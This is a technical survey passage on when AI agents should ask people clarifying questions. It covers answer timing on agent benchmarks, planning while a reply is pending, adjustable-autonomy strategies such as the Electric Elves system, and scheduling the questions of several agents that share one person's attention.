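The value of an answer fell most steeply for goals on MCP-Atlas. A goal supplied 10 percent of the way through a task was almost as good as full instructions, and one supplied at 70 percent was no better than none. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10 percent means the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet and the models chose a different one. A correction halfway through made two of the three models discard three to five actions. At 90 percent, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

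Supplying a missing input on MCP-Atlas helped less from the start, and most of the benefit that remained at 10 percent of the way through the task was gone by 30 percent. At 30 and 50 percent, the success rate was only 0.03 above the rate without the input, although the paper describes inputs as useful until about halfway. When the researchers tested the results by type of task, no input timing gave a statistically significant improvement.

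The abstract's claim that goal information loses nearly all its value after 10 percent of a run is too strong for these figures. On MCP-Atlas, a goal supplied at 30 percent still raised success from 0.40 to 0.50, a quarter of the gain from full instructions. Across the benchmarks, goals supplied at 30 percent also gave a statistically significant improvement on tasks where the missing fact was essential to success.

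On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying the fact even at 90 percent raised success from 0.46 to 0.71 for goals, from 0.63 to 0.75 for inputs and from 0.56 to 0.68 for constraints. These results contradict the abstract's further claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none. The best support for that claim is the fall from 0.33 to 0.25 for late inputs on MCP-Atlas, but that row covers 28 model-task pairs, so the difference amounts to about two pairs.

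The SWE-Bench Pro results probably understate the effect of delay, because some repairs took only one action with full instructions, so all five timings put the message after the same action. Still, a goal supplied at 90 percent kept about two thirds of the gain from full instructions. If nine tenths of the work had been irreversibly committed by then, the bound would have limited the benefit to one tenth of the full gain. Code is easy to revise, which is a plausible reason for the difference.

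TheAgentCompany gives little evidence either way. Its tasks were so hard that agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, and it made no reliable difference when a missing goal was supplied. Later answers did lead to more discarded work. As the message moved from 10 to 90 percent of the run, the share of earlier actions that didn't appear in runs with full instructions rose from 0 to 21.7 percent. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4. These figures are upper limits on waste, since looking around a database may help the agent even if a better-informed agent wouldn't have needed to.

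Newer models have superseded all four that Gulati and colleagues tested. Their experiment also tracks the share of a run completed, which doesn't show how much time is left. An agent that has completed 90 percent of its actions may still have a week to redo them. The experiment measures the effect of earlier work, with no fee, no reply delay and no clock deadline, so its curves can't replace n in the formulas above.

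Another experiment found much less decline. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 165 web tasks whose requests were incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive, then sent a correction partway through. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 14 percent of tasks with no correction, 47 percent with one at 20 percent of the run, and 57 percent with one at 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 47 percent with the early correction to 42 percent with the late one. Opus may have done better with a late correction because it had already learned to navigate the site and could reuse most of its work.

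Zou and colleagues conclude that late corrections are worse for weaker models, but this needs checking because their published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical in every category at three of the four timings.

They also measured success against the number of actions available after the user's message, which is closer to a hard deadline. When the user added a missing detail 60 percent of the way through, Opus succeeded in about 50 percent of tasks within ten more actions and 55 percent within thirty. Sonnet succeeded in about 40 and 44 percent. For these tasks, an answer kept most of its value if at least ten actions remained.

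### When language models choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues let models decide when to ask in 300 sessions, all using tasks from TheAgentCompany. Only GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked any questions, usually after a quarter to a half of the run had passed. The sessions don't show that asking earlier would have led to more success, because supplying a goal earlier didn't reliably help on TheAgentCompany. The questions do look late compared with the results on MCP-Atlas, where the value of supplying a goal fell steeply as the run went on.

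The prompt in these sessions also included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it. According to the abstract, GPT-5.2 asked too much, though it could equally have asked too little, since it asked in about half the sessions and every task had something missing. It succeeded in 3 percent of sessions, compared with 11 percent for Claude, but the models differ in too many ways for this to show whose questions were better.

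Later models in a different setting asked much earlier. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 31 planning and scheduling problems from paid consulting projects. The models could ask a simulated client for missing business facts at any time. Each model asked between 86.7 and 98.3 percent of its questions before writing any code to solve the problem.

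The few later questions were more likely to lead to a confirmed fix than the early ones, which did so 10.6 to 37.0 percent of the time, depending on the model. About 56 percent of the questions DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash asked after it had a first solution led to a confirmed fix, as did about 71 percent of those Hy4 Preview asked when it had a complete solution that hadn't yet passed its own checks. These rates don't show that the models should have held their early questions, because an early question about an ordinary business rule may prevent a mistake without counting as a fix, while a late question often responds to a known fault. The results suggest that agents should ask again when their work reveals a problem they couldn't have foreseen.

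Asking early helps only if the question is about the right thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users put requests for web tasks in their own words and often left requirements out. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, the share of requirements it met on these requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. In the main experiment, where nine models could ask questions at any time, only 24 percent of 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had omitted.

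Better questions could have recovered only part of the loss. Of the cases where rewording the request lowered the score, 17.1 percent lost points only on requirements that the user never mentioned. In 59.9 percent, the agent worked on what the user had asked for and still got it wrong. The formulas above assume that an agent with the right answer will carry out the task correctly. If such an agent would succeed only half the time, D is smaller, and asking justifies the same fee only when more time remains before the deadline.

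## What to do while a reply is pending

An agent can often do something useful while it waits for a reply, but what it does affects how much the answer will be worth. An interim policy is a plan for how the agent behaves between asking a question and receiving the reply.

Suppose the client in the running example wants a table and a summary. The instructions for both are ambiguous. Each part has the payoffs given earlier, and the total payoff is their sum. The agent is 70 percent sure how to build the table and 95 percent sure how to write the summary. Two periods remain, each part takes one period, and the agent can't redo either. Asking a question reduces the total payoff by 3, and the correct answer arrives exactly one period later. If the agent never asks, its expected payoff is 1 for the table and 30 × 0.95 − 20 = 8.5 for the summary, or 9.5 in total. The table below shows the expected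 payoffs if it asks.

| Work done while waiting | Ask about the table | Ask about the summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| Build the table | 6.5 | 8 |
| Write the summary | 15.5 | 6.5 |

The best plan is to ask about the table and write the summary while waiting. An agent that always builds the table first would miss this plan. Its best question would be about the summary, for a total of 8, which is worse than not asking. An agent that does nothing until the reply arrives has time to finish only one part, which is also worse than not asking.

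Choosing the question before the interim policy can also fail. If the summary has to describe the finished table, the agent must build the table first, so an answer about the table would come too late, however uncertain the agent is. The agent therefore has to evaluate each question together with an interim policy.

### A value with three parts

Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, model this joint choice for a robot and its human operator. The robot knows how its actions affect the world and assigns a probability to each of a finite list of candidate reward functions. For each question, it also knows the fee for asking, the probability of each answer, and the distribution and maximum of the reply delay. It can have only one question pending at a time.

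Let b be the agent's belief, c the fee, γ the discount factor, and F(τ) the probability that the reply takes τ steps. An agent that asks question q and follows interim policy π has an expected payoff with three parts:

- the fee: −c
- the payoff earned while waiting: Σ F(τ) × E[the sum of γ^j × R(x_j, b, a_j) for steps j = 0 to τ − 1]
- the value of the situation in which the reply finds the agent: Σ F(τ) × γ^τ × E[Σ P(o | b, q) × V*(x_τ, b′)]

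Here x_j and a_j are the situation and action at step j, and R is the payoff averaged over the belief. V* is the best expected payoff from then on, given the new belief b′ and no further questions. In the example, where nothing is discounted, the best plan has a fee of 3, earns 8.5 while waiting, and leaves the agent in a situation worth 10.

The agent can use averaged payoffs during the wait because its belief doesn't change until the reply arrives. This assumes that the reply delay doesn't depend on which candidate reward is true. If a client who meant B usually took longer to answer, a long silence would be evidence for B, and the agent would have to update its belief while it waited.

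The interim policy can depend on how long the question has been open. If a reply always takes two steps, waiting for it before taking an irreversible action delays that action by two steps just after asking, but by only one step after the first step has passed. An agent may therefore be justified in committing to a guess early in the wait but not just before the reply is due.

### Finding the best pair

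The algorithm in Cohn and colleagues, called JQTP for "joint query and transient policy", works through the questions one at a time:

1. For each possible answer, it computes the new belief and solves an ordinary planning problem to find what every reachable situation would then be worth.
2. It averages those values over the answers. The result for each situation is the payoff the agent can expect if the reply arrives there.
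3. It works backward from the latest possible reply time to find the interim policy that earns the most, counting both the payoffs during the wait and the value at the end of it.
4. After doing this for every question, it picks the question and interim policy with the highest total after the fee.

The result is optimal if the agent can ask only one question, and only now. In practice the agent plans again after each reply, so it may ask more questions, but the original calculation doesn't include their value. As with the one-question rules described earlier, the agent can therefore reject a first question whose value depends on a possible second. The calculation also doesn't account for how asking a minor question prevents the agent from asking a more important one until the human replies.

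Most of the computation is in the first step, because each possible new belief requires its own planning problem. Cohn and colleagues reduce the work by grouping similar beliefs and solving one problem for each group. If the average payoffs under two beliefs differ by at most ε for every situation and action, then a fixed policy's average payoff differs by at most ε per step, and its discounted total by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Cohn and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to the difference between the values of the best policies under the two beliefs. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 10ε, so the guarantee is useful only when the beliefs imply nearly identical payoffs.

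### The machine-configuration experiment

Cohn and colleagues tested JQTP on an agent that assembles a machine from three components, each of which can be one of three types. Selecting a component takes one step and assigning its type takes another, so the task needs at least six steps. The agent can't change a type once it has assigned it. Each step before the machine is complete carries a penalty of 0.2, and the discount factor is 0.9.

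In each of 180 trials, the researchers drew ten candidate rewards at random, with the payoff for each type between 0 and 3, and had the agent treat all ten as equally likely. An agent could ask only once, at the start, which type the user would choose for a component. Asking had no fee, and the correct answer arrived exactly two steps later.

The agent using JQTP earned the most. It asked about a component it was unsure of and assigned the ones it was surer of while it waited. The next best agent assigned components in a fixed order and chose the most useful question for that order. It sometimes had to pass over a better question because the answer would have come too late, after it had assigned the component. An agent that never asked came third, and an agent that always waited for the reply came last.

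Two idle steps in this task add penalties of 0.2 and 0.18, and discounting reduces the value of everything that follows by 19 percent. If a machine built without asking is worth 2, an agent that waits two steps for an answer breaks even only if the answer raises the machine's value to at least 2.94.

JQTP was certain to come first on average, because it is optimal when the agent can ask only one question and must ask it at the start. The results for the other three agents are more informative, because the value of asking depended on what the agent did while it waited. The experiment doesn't show how well JQTP handles random delays or several questions in a row.

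In this experiment, the agent did nearly as well with 20 groups of beliefs as with all 382 beliefs that could follow a question, and it needed only about 30 percent of the computation. Cohn and colleagues point out that only ten of the 382 were distinct (three for each component, plus the original belief). Most of the saving therefore came from not solving the same problem repeatedly. Performance declined gradually when the researchers used fewer groups and the algorithm had to merge distinct beliefs.

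### Working while the question is open

While waiting for a reply, an agent can most safely do work that doesn't depend on the answer. In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent with an open question can continue such work, for example extracting supplier prices, or look for the answer on its own.

Once the independent work runs out, the agent must either wait or start on its best guess. Let w be the loss from one period of delay and R the loss from undoing one period of wrong work. In the running example, starting on A one period before the reply saves w with probability 0.7 and loses R with probability 0.3, so the agent should start if 0.7w exceeds 0.3R. If w is 1, R must be below 2.33. Writing a draft in a separate file would probably meet this condition, but emailing the client's colleagues would not.

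Some recent systems let language models work this way. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) extends a method that lets a model make new tool calls while earlier ones are still running, so that it also covers messages from the user. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes agents, built on Qwen models without extra training, that can take in new information while they reason. In one test, an agent started on a mathematics or image question and received a missing detail or a correction after a set number of reasoning steps. The agents could use the new information, but the later it came, the less accurate they were. Accuracy fell somewhat faster on image questions, partly because these needed less reasoning and the agent had sometimes answered before the information arrived. An agent that knows a reply is coming can avoid this last problem by holding back its final answer.

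### Observations that arrive late

An unanswered question adds little to the state of a POMDP when the agent can see its own work and the instruction doesn't change. Planning is harder if a late answer is about something that keeps changing. For example, a robot asks whether a corridor is clear and gets the answer ten minutes later. The answer describes the corridor as it was, so the robot has to work out what may have happened since.

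For a fixed delay, *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the standard solution, which is to plan over an augmented state made up of the last state the agent observed and every action it has taken since. Anything older is redundant because the process is Markov. The augmented state space can still become very large. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) describes the equivalent problem for actions that take effect m steps late, where the state must include the m pending actions. With four possible actions and a delay of five steps, each ordinary state has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible lists of pending actions.

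With random delays, several observations may arrive at once, or none. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) converts this case into an ordinary POMDP by adding a buffer of observations that haven't arrived to the state. The agent then needs a belief about both the buffer's contents and the world. *Delayed Observation Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (Varakantham and Marecki, 2012) gives an approximate planning method for such problems that adjusts the policy as observations arrive. On standard test problems with added delays, this method found better policies than methods that ignored the delays.

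### Taking the decision back

Cohn and colleagues assume that every question receives an answer by a known time, but people sometimes never reply. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe plan for silence with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the agent follows until it or a person makes the decision. At each step, the agent can hand the decision to a person (H), decide itself (A), or accept a penalty to postpone the deadline (D). In the strategy HA, for example, the agent asks a person and then decides itself if no reply comes by a chosen time.

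Let P(t) be the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) the probability that no reply has come by time T. Let Q_H(t) and Q_A(t) be the expected payoffs from the person's decision and the agent's own decision at time t, and let W(t) be the total cost of having waited until then. If the agent takes the decision back at time T, the expected utility of HA is

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)].

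The first term covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers cases where no reply does. The formula has no separate penalty for asking, although the working system included one.

Postponing by v at time u, for a price d, moves the agent back to an earlier and cheaper part of the waiting-cost curve. A decision made at a later time t is then worth

Q(t) − W(u) − [W(t − v) − W(u − v)] − d,

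where Q is the expected payoff from whoever makes the decision. The agent still pays for the waiting it did before the postponement.

In the running example, suppose the human gives a certain answer with probability 0.2 per period, so waiting one more period has an expected benefit of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Because the client grows impatient, the penalty for waiting starts at 0.3 in the first period and rises by 0.3 each period. In the sixth period it reaches 1.8, which equals the expected benefit, so the agent should take the decision back after five periods. The agent can also postpone the deadline by five periods for a penalty of 2, which resets the client's impatience.

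| Strategy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| A: act at once | 1.00 |
| H: ask and wait as long as it takes | −0.50 |
| HA: ask, then act after five periods of silence | 1.47 |
| HDA: ask, postpone after five periods, act after five more | 1.95 |

Asking is worth its fee only because the agent can later reverse its decision to wait. If it had to choose between acting at once and waiting indefinitely, it would not ask. The option to postpone adds 0.48, because there is a 33 percent chance that the agent is still waiting after five periods, and postponing at that point gains 3.47 for a fee of 2, a net gain of 1.47.

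No single strategy is best for every problem, and Scerri and colleagues prove that there is no fixed limit on how many postponements an optimal strategy may contain. They generated random problems with 3 to 25 possible decision makers and waiting costs that grew exponentially. In 70 percent of cases, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control. The best strategy was usually to leave the decision with the best decision maker when waiting costs grew very slowly, and to give that decision maker a short time before taking the decision back when they grew quickly. Longer strategies were mostly useful between these extremes.

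People can also take control without being asked. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes the human's tendency to override the agent and the cost of switching in its model. The agent keeps control while the advantage of human control is below a threshold, and this threshold falls as the human becomes more likely to step in.

### The Electric Elves in use

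Scerri and colleagues used these ideas to fix E-Elves, the office system whose early version acted on its own after five minutes of silence. In the new version, each user's agent, Friday, planned with a Markov decision process that had 2,800 states for each meeting. Each state included information such as the time, the user's location, any response from the user and earlier postponements. The reward function effectively ruled out a fourth postponement of the same meeting. The planner treated any reply from a user as correct.

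Ten users worked with the system between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes on its own. None of the first version's serious mistakes recurred, and the group sent very few emails about delays. Most of the remaining errors were small, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. The study compared one research group before and after, with no control group. Users also adapted to the agents, and some came to meetings a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't treat them as late and postpone the meeting.

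The next table compares the expected utilities from the simple formulas with the strategies that Friday's planner chose. D still stands for postponing, so DDHA means postponing twice, asking, and then acting if no reply comes.

| Meeting and user's location | A | HA | HDA | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDHDA |
| Small meeting, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDHA |
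| Small meeting, at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 | HA |
| Large meeting, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large meeting, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Large meeting, at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 | HA |

The user was an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large meetings. Waiting indefinitely had a negative expected utility in every case, from −277 to about −2 × 10¹⁷. The extreme values come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, but the conclusion that Friday should eventually take back control of the decision is plausible when a room full of people is waiting.

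Scerri and colleagues say the formulas match the planner almost exactly if one ignores initial postponements. That is a large exception, since four of the six strategies begin with two postponements. The planner used the extra time to learn more about where the user was, which the formulas don't model. The formulas were therefore much better at predicting how Friday would behave after asking than when it would ask.

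In the planner's policies, the number of states in which Friday would ask first rose and then fell as the penalty for postponing a meeting or keeping people waiting increased. Friday could act alone when the penalty for keeping people waiting was low, because mistakes did little harm, but when it was very high Friday couldn't risk a slow reply. Users who disagreed with the result could set constraints, such as forbidding Friday to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting.

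The same system ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings. Conditions changed little between auctions, so Scerri and colleagues replaced the planner with three lines of code that carried out HA. In a replay of three auctions, the code and the planner closed the bidding at times that differed by no more than six percent of the available auction time. An agent whose users reply at similar speeds and whose tasks have similar deadlines may also need only a well-chosen time limit.

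### Choosing the hand-over time exactly

Friday's planner divided time into steps, which can cause trouble when a deadline is only seconds away. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) point out in *RIAACT* that long steps can miss the right moment for a hand-over, while very short ones create too many states. They add that a standard semi-Markov model allows actions to take a random amount of time, but its policy depends only on the state and so can't respond to an approaching deadline.

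Their alternative is a time-dependent Markov decision process with a small number of states, such as "the human has control" or "the human has decided and the agents disagree". For each state and action, it computes the expected payoff as a continuous function of the time left. The agent switches actions where two of these curves cross.

In their example, a human and six fire-engine agents must decide which fires to fight, with at most ten buildings at stake. The human needs about three seconds to decide and the agents about half a second. The human's decision saves 7.5 buildings if the agents disagree with it and 6 if they agree, while the agents' own decision saves 5 or 6. The best policy is for the agents to give the human control until 3.9 seconds before the deadline. A human who hasn't yet decided should hand control back when 3.6 seconds remain. A planner with five-second steps couldn't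 represent either time.

In the model, the human and the agents can also spend time resolving a disagreement, which takes nine seconds on average with a standard deviation of five. When the human disagrees with the agents' decision, resolving the disagreement is worthwhile only if at least 14.8 seconds remain. With less time, the agents should carry out the disputed decision, because a better one has no value if it comes after the deadline.

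Schurr and colleagues then tested RIAACT in a disaster simulation with a simulated human, where fires would spread out of control after 8.7 seconds. They compared it with always accepting the human's decision and always rejecting it, with 50 runs per setting. RIAACT saved more buildings on average than either rule, but its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. The difference was still statistically significant when resolution took an average of 12 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, which is puzzling because there was only about a 5 percent chance of resolving a disagreement in time. The experiment didn't include a planner with fixed time steps, so it doesn't measure how much treating time as continuous improved the decisions.

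## When the agent can look for the answer itself

An agent that isn't sure whether a client means fiscal or calendar quarters may not need to ask, because last year's reports might show which the client uses. Searching them could spare the client an interruption, but it takes time and may turn up nothing. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang and colleagues work out when an agent should search, when it should ask, and what should happen when several agents need the same person.

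### Searching, working and asking

In their model, a task is complete once the agent has found the missing fact and finished every step that doesn't depend on it. In their example, an agent buys supplies for a manager without knowing the longest acceptable delivery time. The agent can still collect the suppliers' prices, and it may find the limit in earlier orders.

At the start of each period, the agent can submit a question, which stays open until the human answers it or the agent withdraws it. The human is available with probability a in each period and can answer a question in the same period it arrives. In each period, the agent can also search the records, do one unit of independent work, or wait. It can't search and work in the same period, but it can do either while a question is open.

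The records contain the fact with probability p. If they do, each search finds it with probability α. A failed search makes it more likely that the fact isn't there, so after k failures the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this chance is 0.30 for the first search, 0.21 after one failure, 0.14 after two and 0.04 after four. The number of failures is all the agent needs to remember about its search.

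The agent tries to minimize the expected total of four costs:

- a delay cost w for each period the task is unfinished
- a cost c for each search
- a submission fee κ for notifying the human of a question
- an answer fee η for the time the human spends answering

The fee of 3 in the running example doesn't distinguish the last two costs, but the difference matters here because an agent that withdraws its question incurs only the submission fee.

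### How many failed searches before asking

Wang and colleagues prove that once an agent has finished all the work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, its best policy has two thresholds on the number of failed searches. One determines when it should ask, and the other when it should stop searching while it waits for an answer.

With a question open and the human away, another search is worthwhile if

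q(k) × (η + w/a) > c.

A successful search saves the answer fee and an average wait of 1/a periods. This saving excludes the submission fee, which the agent has already paid. In the paper's example, w and η are 1, c is 0.1 and a is 0.5, with p and α as above, so a success saves 3. After four failures, another search has an expected benefit of 0.13, which exceeds its cost of 0.1. After five, the expected benefit is only 0.07, so the agent should stop searching.

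If the agent searches before asking, a successful search also saves the submission fee. Suppose it has done neither yet. If it asks now, there is a 0.5 chance that the human answers at once for a fee of 1. Searching first would cost 1.96 on average, including whatever follows a failed search but excluding the submission fee. Leaving that fee aside, asking now therefore saves 0.5 × (1.96 − 1) = 0.48 on average. Searching first has a 0.3 chance of making the question unnecessary, so the two plans are equally good when the submission fee is 0.48/0.3 = 1.6.

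The same calculation after each failure gives the following thresholds.

| Submission fee | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.60 | 0 |
| 1.60 to 3.06 | 1 |
| 3.06 to 5.96 | 2 |
| 5.96 to 11.72 | 3 |
| 11.72 to 23.00 | 4 |
| 23.00 to 46.13 | 5 |
| 46.13 to 93.07 | 6 |

With a fee of 1.5 for asking, the agent asks at once and keeps searching while the human is away. With a fee of 3, it asks after one failed search, and with a fee of 60, after six. An agent already waiting for an answer would skip that sixth search, but one that hasn't asked makes it because success could still spare it the fee. Search is an exception to the rule that the best time to ask is now or never, because each attempt may remove the need to ask.

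### Why other work can make it right to ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask, even though it can keep busy while it looks for the answer. In their example, the delay cost and both fees are 1, a search costs 0.1, and the human is available half the time. A single search settles whether the records contain the fact, and it succeeds with probability 0.5. The table gives the expected total cost of each plan.

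| Situation | Search first, ask if it fails | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One unit of other work, no searching after asking | 3.60 | 4.00 |

An agent with no other work should search first. One unit of work delays that plan by an average of 0.50 units, because the agent still has to do the work after a successful search. If the search fails, it can do the work while it waits for the human, so the work adds no delay. An agent that asks at once works while the human answers, and searches only if the human is away. The work then adds delay only if the human is away and the search succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average delay is 0.25 units.

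Asking becomes the better plan by 0.05, and the chance that the human has to answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75. With these costs, adding the unit of work changes the best first move whenever p is between 0.42 and 0.525.

The table's last row describes an interface that treats asking as a handoff, so the agent can't search after submitting a question. Asking at once then has an expected cost of 4.00, compared with 3.60 for searching first, so the agent should search first. If the agent can keep searching and withdraw its question, the lowest expected cost falls to 3.55, but the human again answers 75 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Faster completion lowers the expected cost by 0.75 and fewer searches lower it by 0.05, while submission fees add 0.50 and answer fees add 0.25.

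The human does more work for a small gain, so the result depends on whether the fees accurately reflect the burden of an interruption. If the answer fee were above 1.2 instead of 1, the agent should search first even with the option to withdraw.

Both effects also occur outside this narrow example. Wang and colleagues tested settings in which the agent could search repeatedly. At each level of work, another unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88 percent of the settings. The option to withdraw always lowered the cost, by 1.9 to 6.6 percent on average, and it raised the number of answers in 19 to 40 percent of settings. A low number of questions is therefore poor evidence that an agent is using a person's time well.

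### Several agents and one person

Many people now supervise more than one agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10 percent of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, run at least three Codex agents at once at some point each week. If several agents need answers at the same time, the others have to wait while the person answers one.

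Wang and colleagues extend their model so that the human can answer at most one question per period and a central controller chooses every agent's action. They prove that no score based only on a question's own task, such as its urgency or the chance of finding the answer in the records, guarantees that sending the human the highest-scoring question is optimal.

The proof uses three tasks in which the agent has no independent work left. The human is always available, one search shows whether the records contain the fact, and each search costs 0.01. Submitting a question and getting an answer costs 0.10 in total.

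| Task | Delay cost per period | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 75% |
| Y | 1 | 10% |
| Z | 0.5 | 0% |

If only X and Y are waiting, the human should answer X first while Y's agent searches. The total expected cost is 6.10, compared with 6.14 for the reverse order. The first period costs 5.11 either way. Later periods add an expected 0.99 if X goes first, because Y will probably still need an answer, and 1.03 if Y goes first, because X has a one-in-four chance of still needing one.

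Adding Z reverses the order. The cost of the first period is now 5.61 whether the human answers X or Y. If X goes first, Y and Z will probably both need answers, and the remaining cost is 2.04 on average. If Y goes first, X's search will probably succeed and leave the human free for Z, so the remaining cost is 1.75 on average. The human should therefore answer Y first, although nothing about X or Y has changed. A score computed for each task separately can't give the right order both with and without Z.

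Such reversals are rare, so a good score can still work well in practice. Among 3,942 random sets of three tasks in which one of the first two should clearly come before the other, adding the third reversed their order in 2.0 percent of sets and changed which question the human should answer first in 0.8 percent.

Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, use one to assign human operators who help a fleet of robots. For each robot, they compute the extra penalty on help at which the robot would do just as well without it, and they send operators to the robots with the highest values. In their simulations, this performed close to the best possible policy. But in their model, a stuck robot stays stuck until an operator helps it, whereas the agents in the three-task example can sometimes remove their own need for help.

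### Putting a price on a person's attention

Solving the whole problem exactly is practical only for a few tasks. Wang and colleagues approximate it with smaller problems that they can solve exactly, covering each task alone and each pair of tasks. Let V_i be the lowest expected cost of task i if it had a human to itself, and V_ij the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they shared one. The difference

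Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j

is the extra cost that the two tasks cause by sharing. Suppose two agents have no work left and no chance of finding their answers, their delay costs are 4 and 1, and the human is available half the time. The human should answer the more urgent question first, so the other waits two extra periods on average, and Δ_ij is 2.

The approximation adds up V_i for all tasks and Δ_ij for all pairs. In each period, the Pairwise Coordination Policy picks the combination of questions, searches and work with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack their facts. In the three-task example, one answer is enough to reach that point, so the policy correctly starts by sending Y's question to the human.

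Adding up pairs can miss a bottleneck that only a larger group creates. Suppose twelve equally urgent tasks each have nine periods of independent work, no search can succeed, there are no fees, and the human is always available. Any two questions could wait several periods without causing a delay, so every Δ_ij is at first 0, but twelve questions can't all wait. If the policy postpones questions whenever the estimates are tied, its total cost is 163, while the lowest possible is 114. Wang and colleagues avoid this loss by breaking ties in favour of having the human answer a question.

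When no search can still succeed, the pairwise policy is also guaranteed to have an expected cost of at most twice the lowest possible. Every policy costs at least the fees plus the delay costs that accrue while the agents finish their work. Every policy also costs at least the fees plus the delay costs that accrue because the human can answer only one question at a time. The pairwise policy costs at most the fees plus both kinds of delay cost. Neither kind can exceed the best policy's cost minus the fees, so the total is at most double the best policy's cost.

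This guarantee doesn't cover cases in which searching is still useful, which are the ones that distinguish the model from ordinary scheduling. For these cases, the paper gives a bound that has to be checked separately for each set of tasks, and each check takes about as much computation as finding the best policy. It is an open question whether a bound of some fixed multiple of the lowest cost would hold for all of them.

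### How the pairwise policy performed

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic portfolios, each with three or four tasks and small enough to solve exactly. They varied the amount of independent work, how often the human was available, and the cost and success rate of searching. They compared the policy with three standard rules and with a task-by-task policy that plans each task as if it had its own human.

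| Policy | Mean excess over lowest cost | Largest excess | Mean saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.07% | 1.87% | |
| Task by task | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

The savings of 18 to 31 percent over the standard rules come mostly from balancing searching against asking within each task, since the task-by-task policy achieves nearly all of them. The rules are also easy to beat, because two of them never search and the third always searches once before asking, however unlikely the search is to find anything. Always asking the most urgent question exceeded the lowest cost by 6.3 percent on average when the human was always available, and by 60.1 percent when the human was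 available a quarter of the time.

Accounting for shared attention matters more when many agents need the same person. In simulations, the pairwise policy's average saving over the task-by-task policy rose from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48. The task-by-task policy searches too little because it does not account for how a successful search also frees the human for other agents.

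In a further experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carried out the tasks. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver within an unstated time limit. It first picked out the current price quotes from a list that included old and draft ones, then calculated the total costs. A search returned six documents, which contained the real limit only if the search had succeeded. A scripted human supplied the limit when answering a question. Every portfolio had four tasks, and each search had a 0.24 chance of success at first. The table gives the mean cost over ten portfolios for each setting.

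| Human available | Search cost | Pairwise | Task by task | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| 25% of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| 25% of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The last row shows what a search is worth to the other agents. For a single agent, a successful search would save an answer fee of 0.5 and a wait of four periods, so the expected benefit of a first search is 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08. This is less than the search cost of 1.5, so the task-by-task policy never searches. The pairwise policy made 3.6 searches per portfolio and needed 3.0 answers instead of 4.0.

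Its average saving per portfolio in this setting was 11.2 percent, but the standard deviation across the ten portfolios was 27.2 percent, so these runs alone are weak evidence of an advantage. The agents made no mistakes, so the model describes these runs exactly. Simulating it gives stronger evidence, with an average saving of 9.4 percent over 5,000 portfolios in the same setting.

The policies chose when each agent would search, work or ask, and the language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, only carried out the steps. It chose the right supplier all 640 times and never misjudged whether a search had succeeded. The experiment shows that a language model can follow such a schedule in a task built to fit it, but doesn't measure how well language models choose when to ask.

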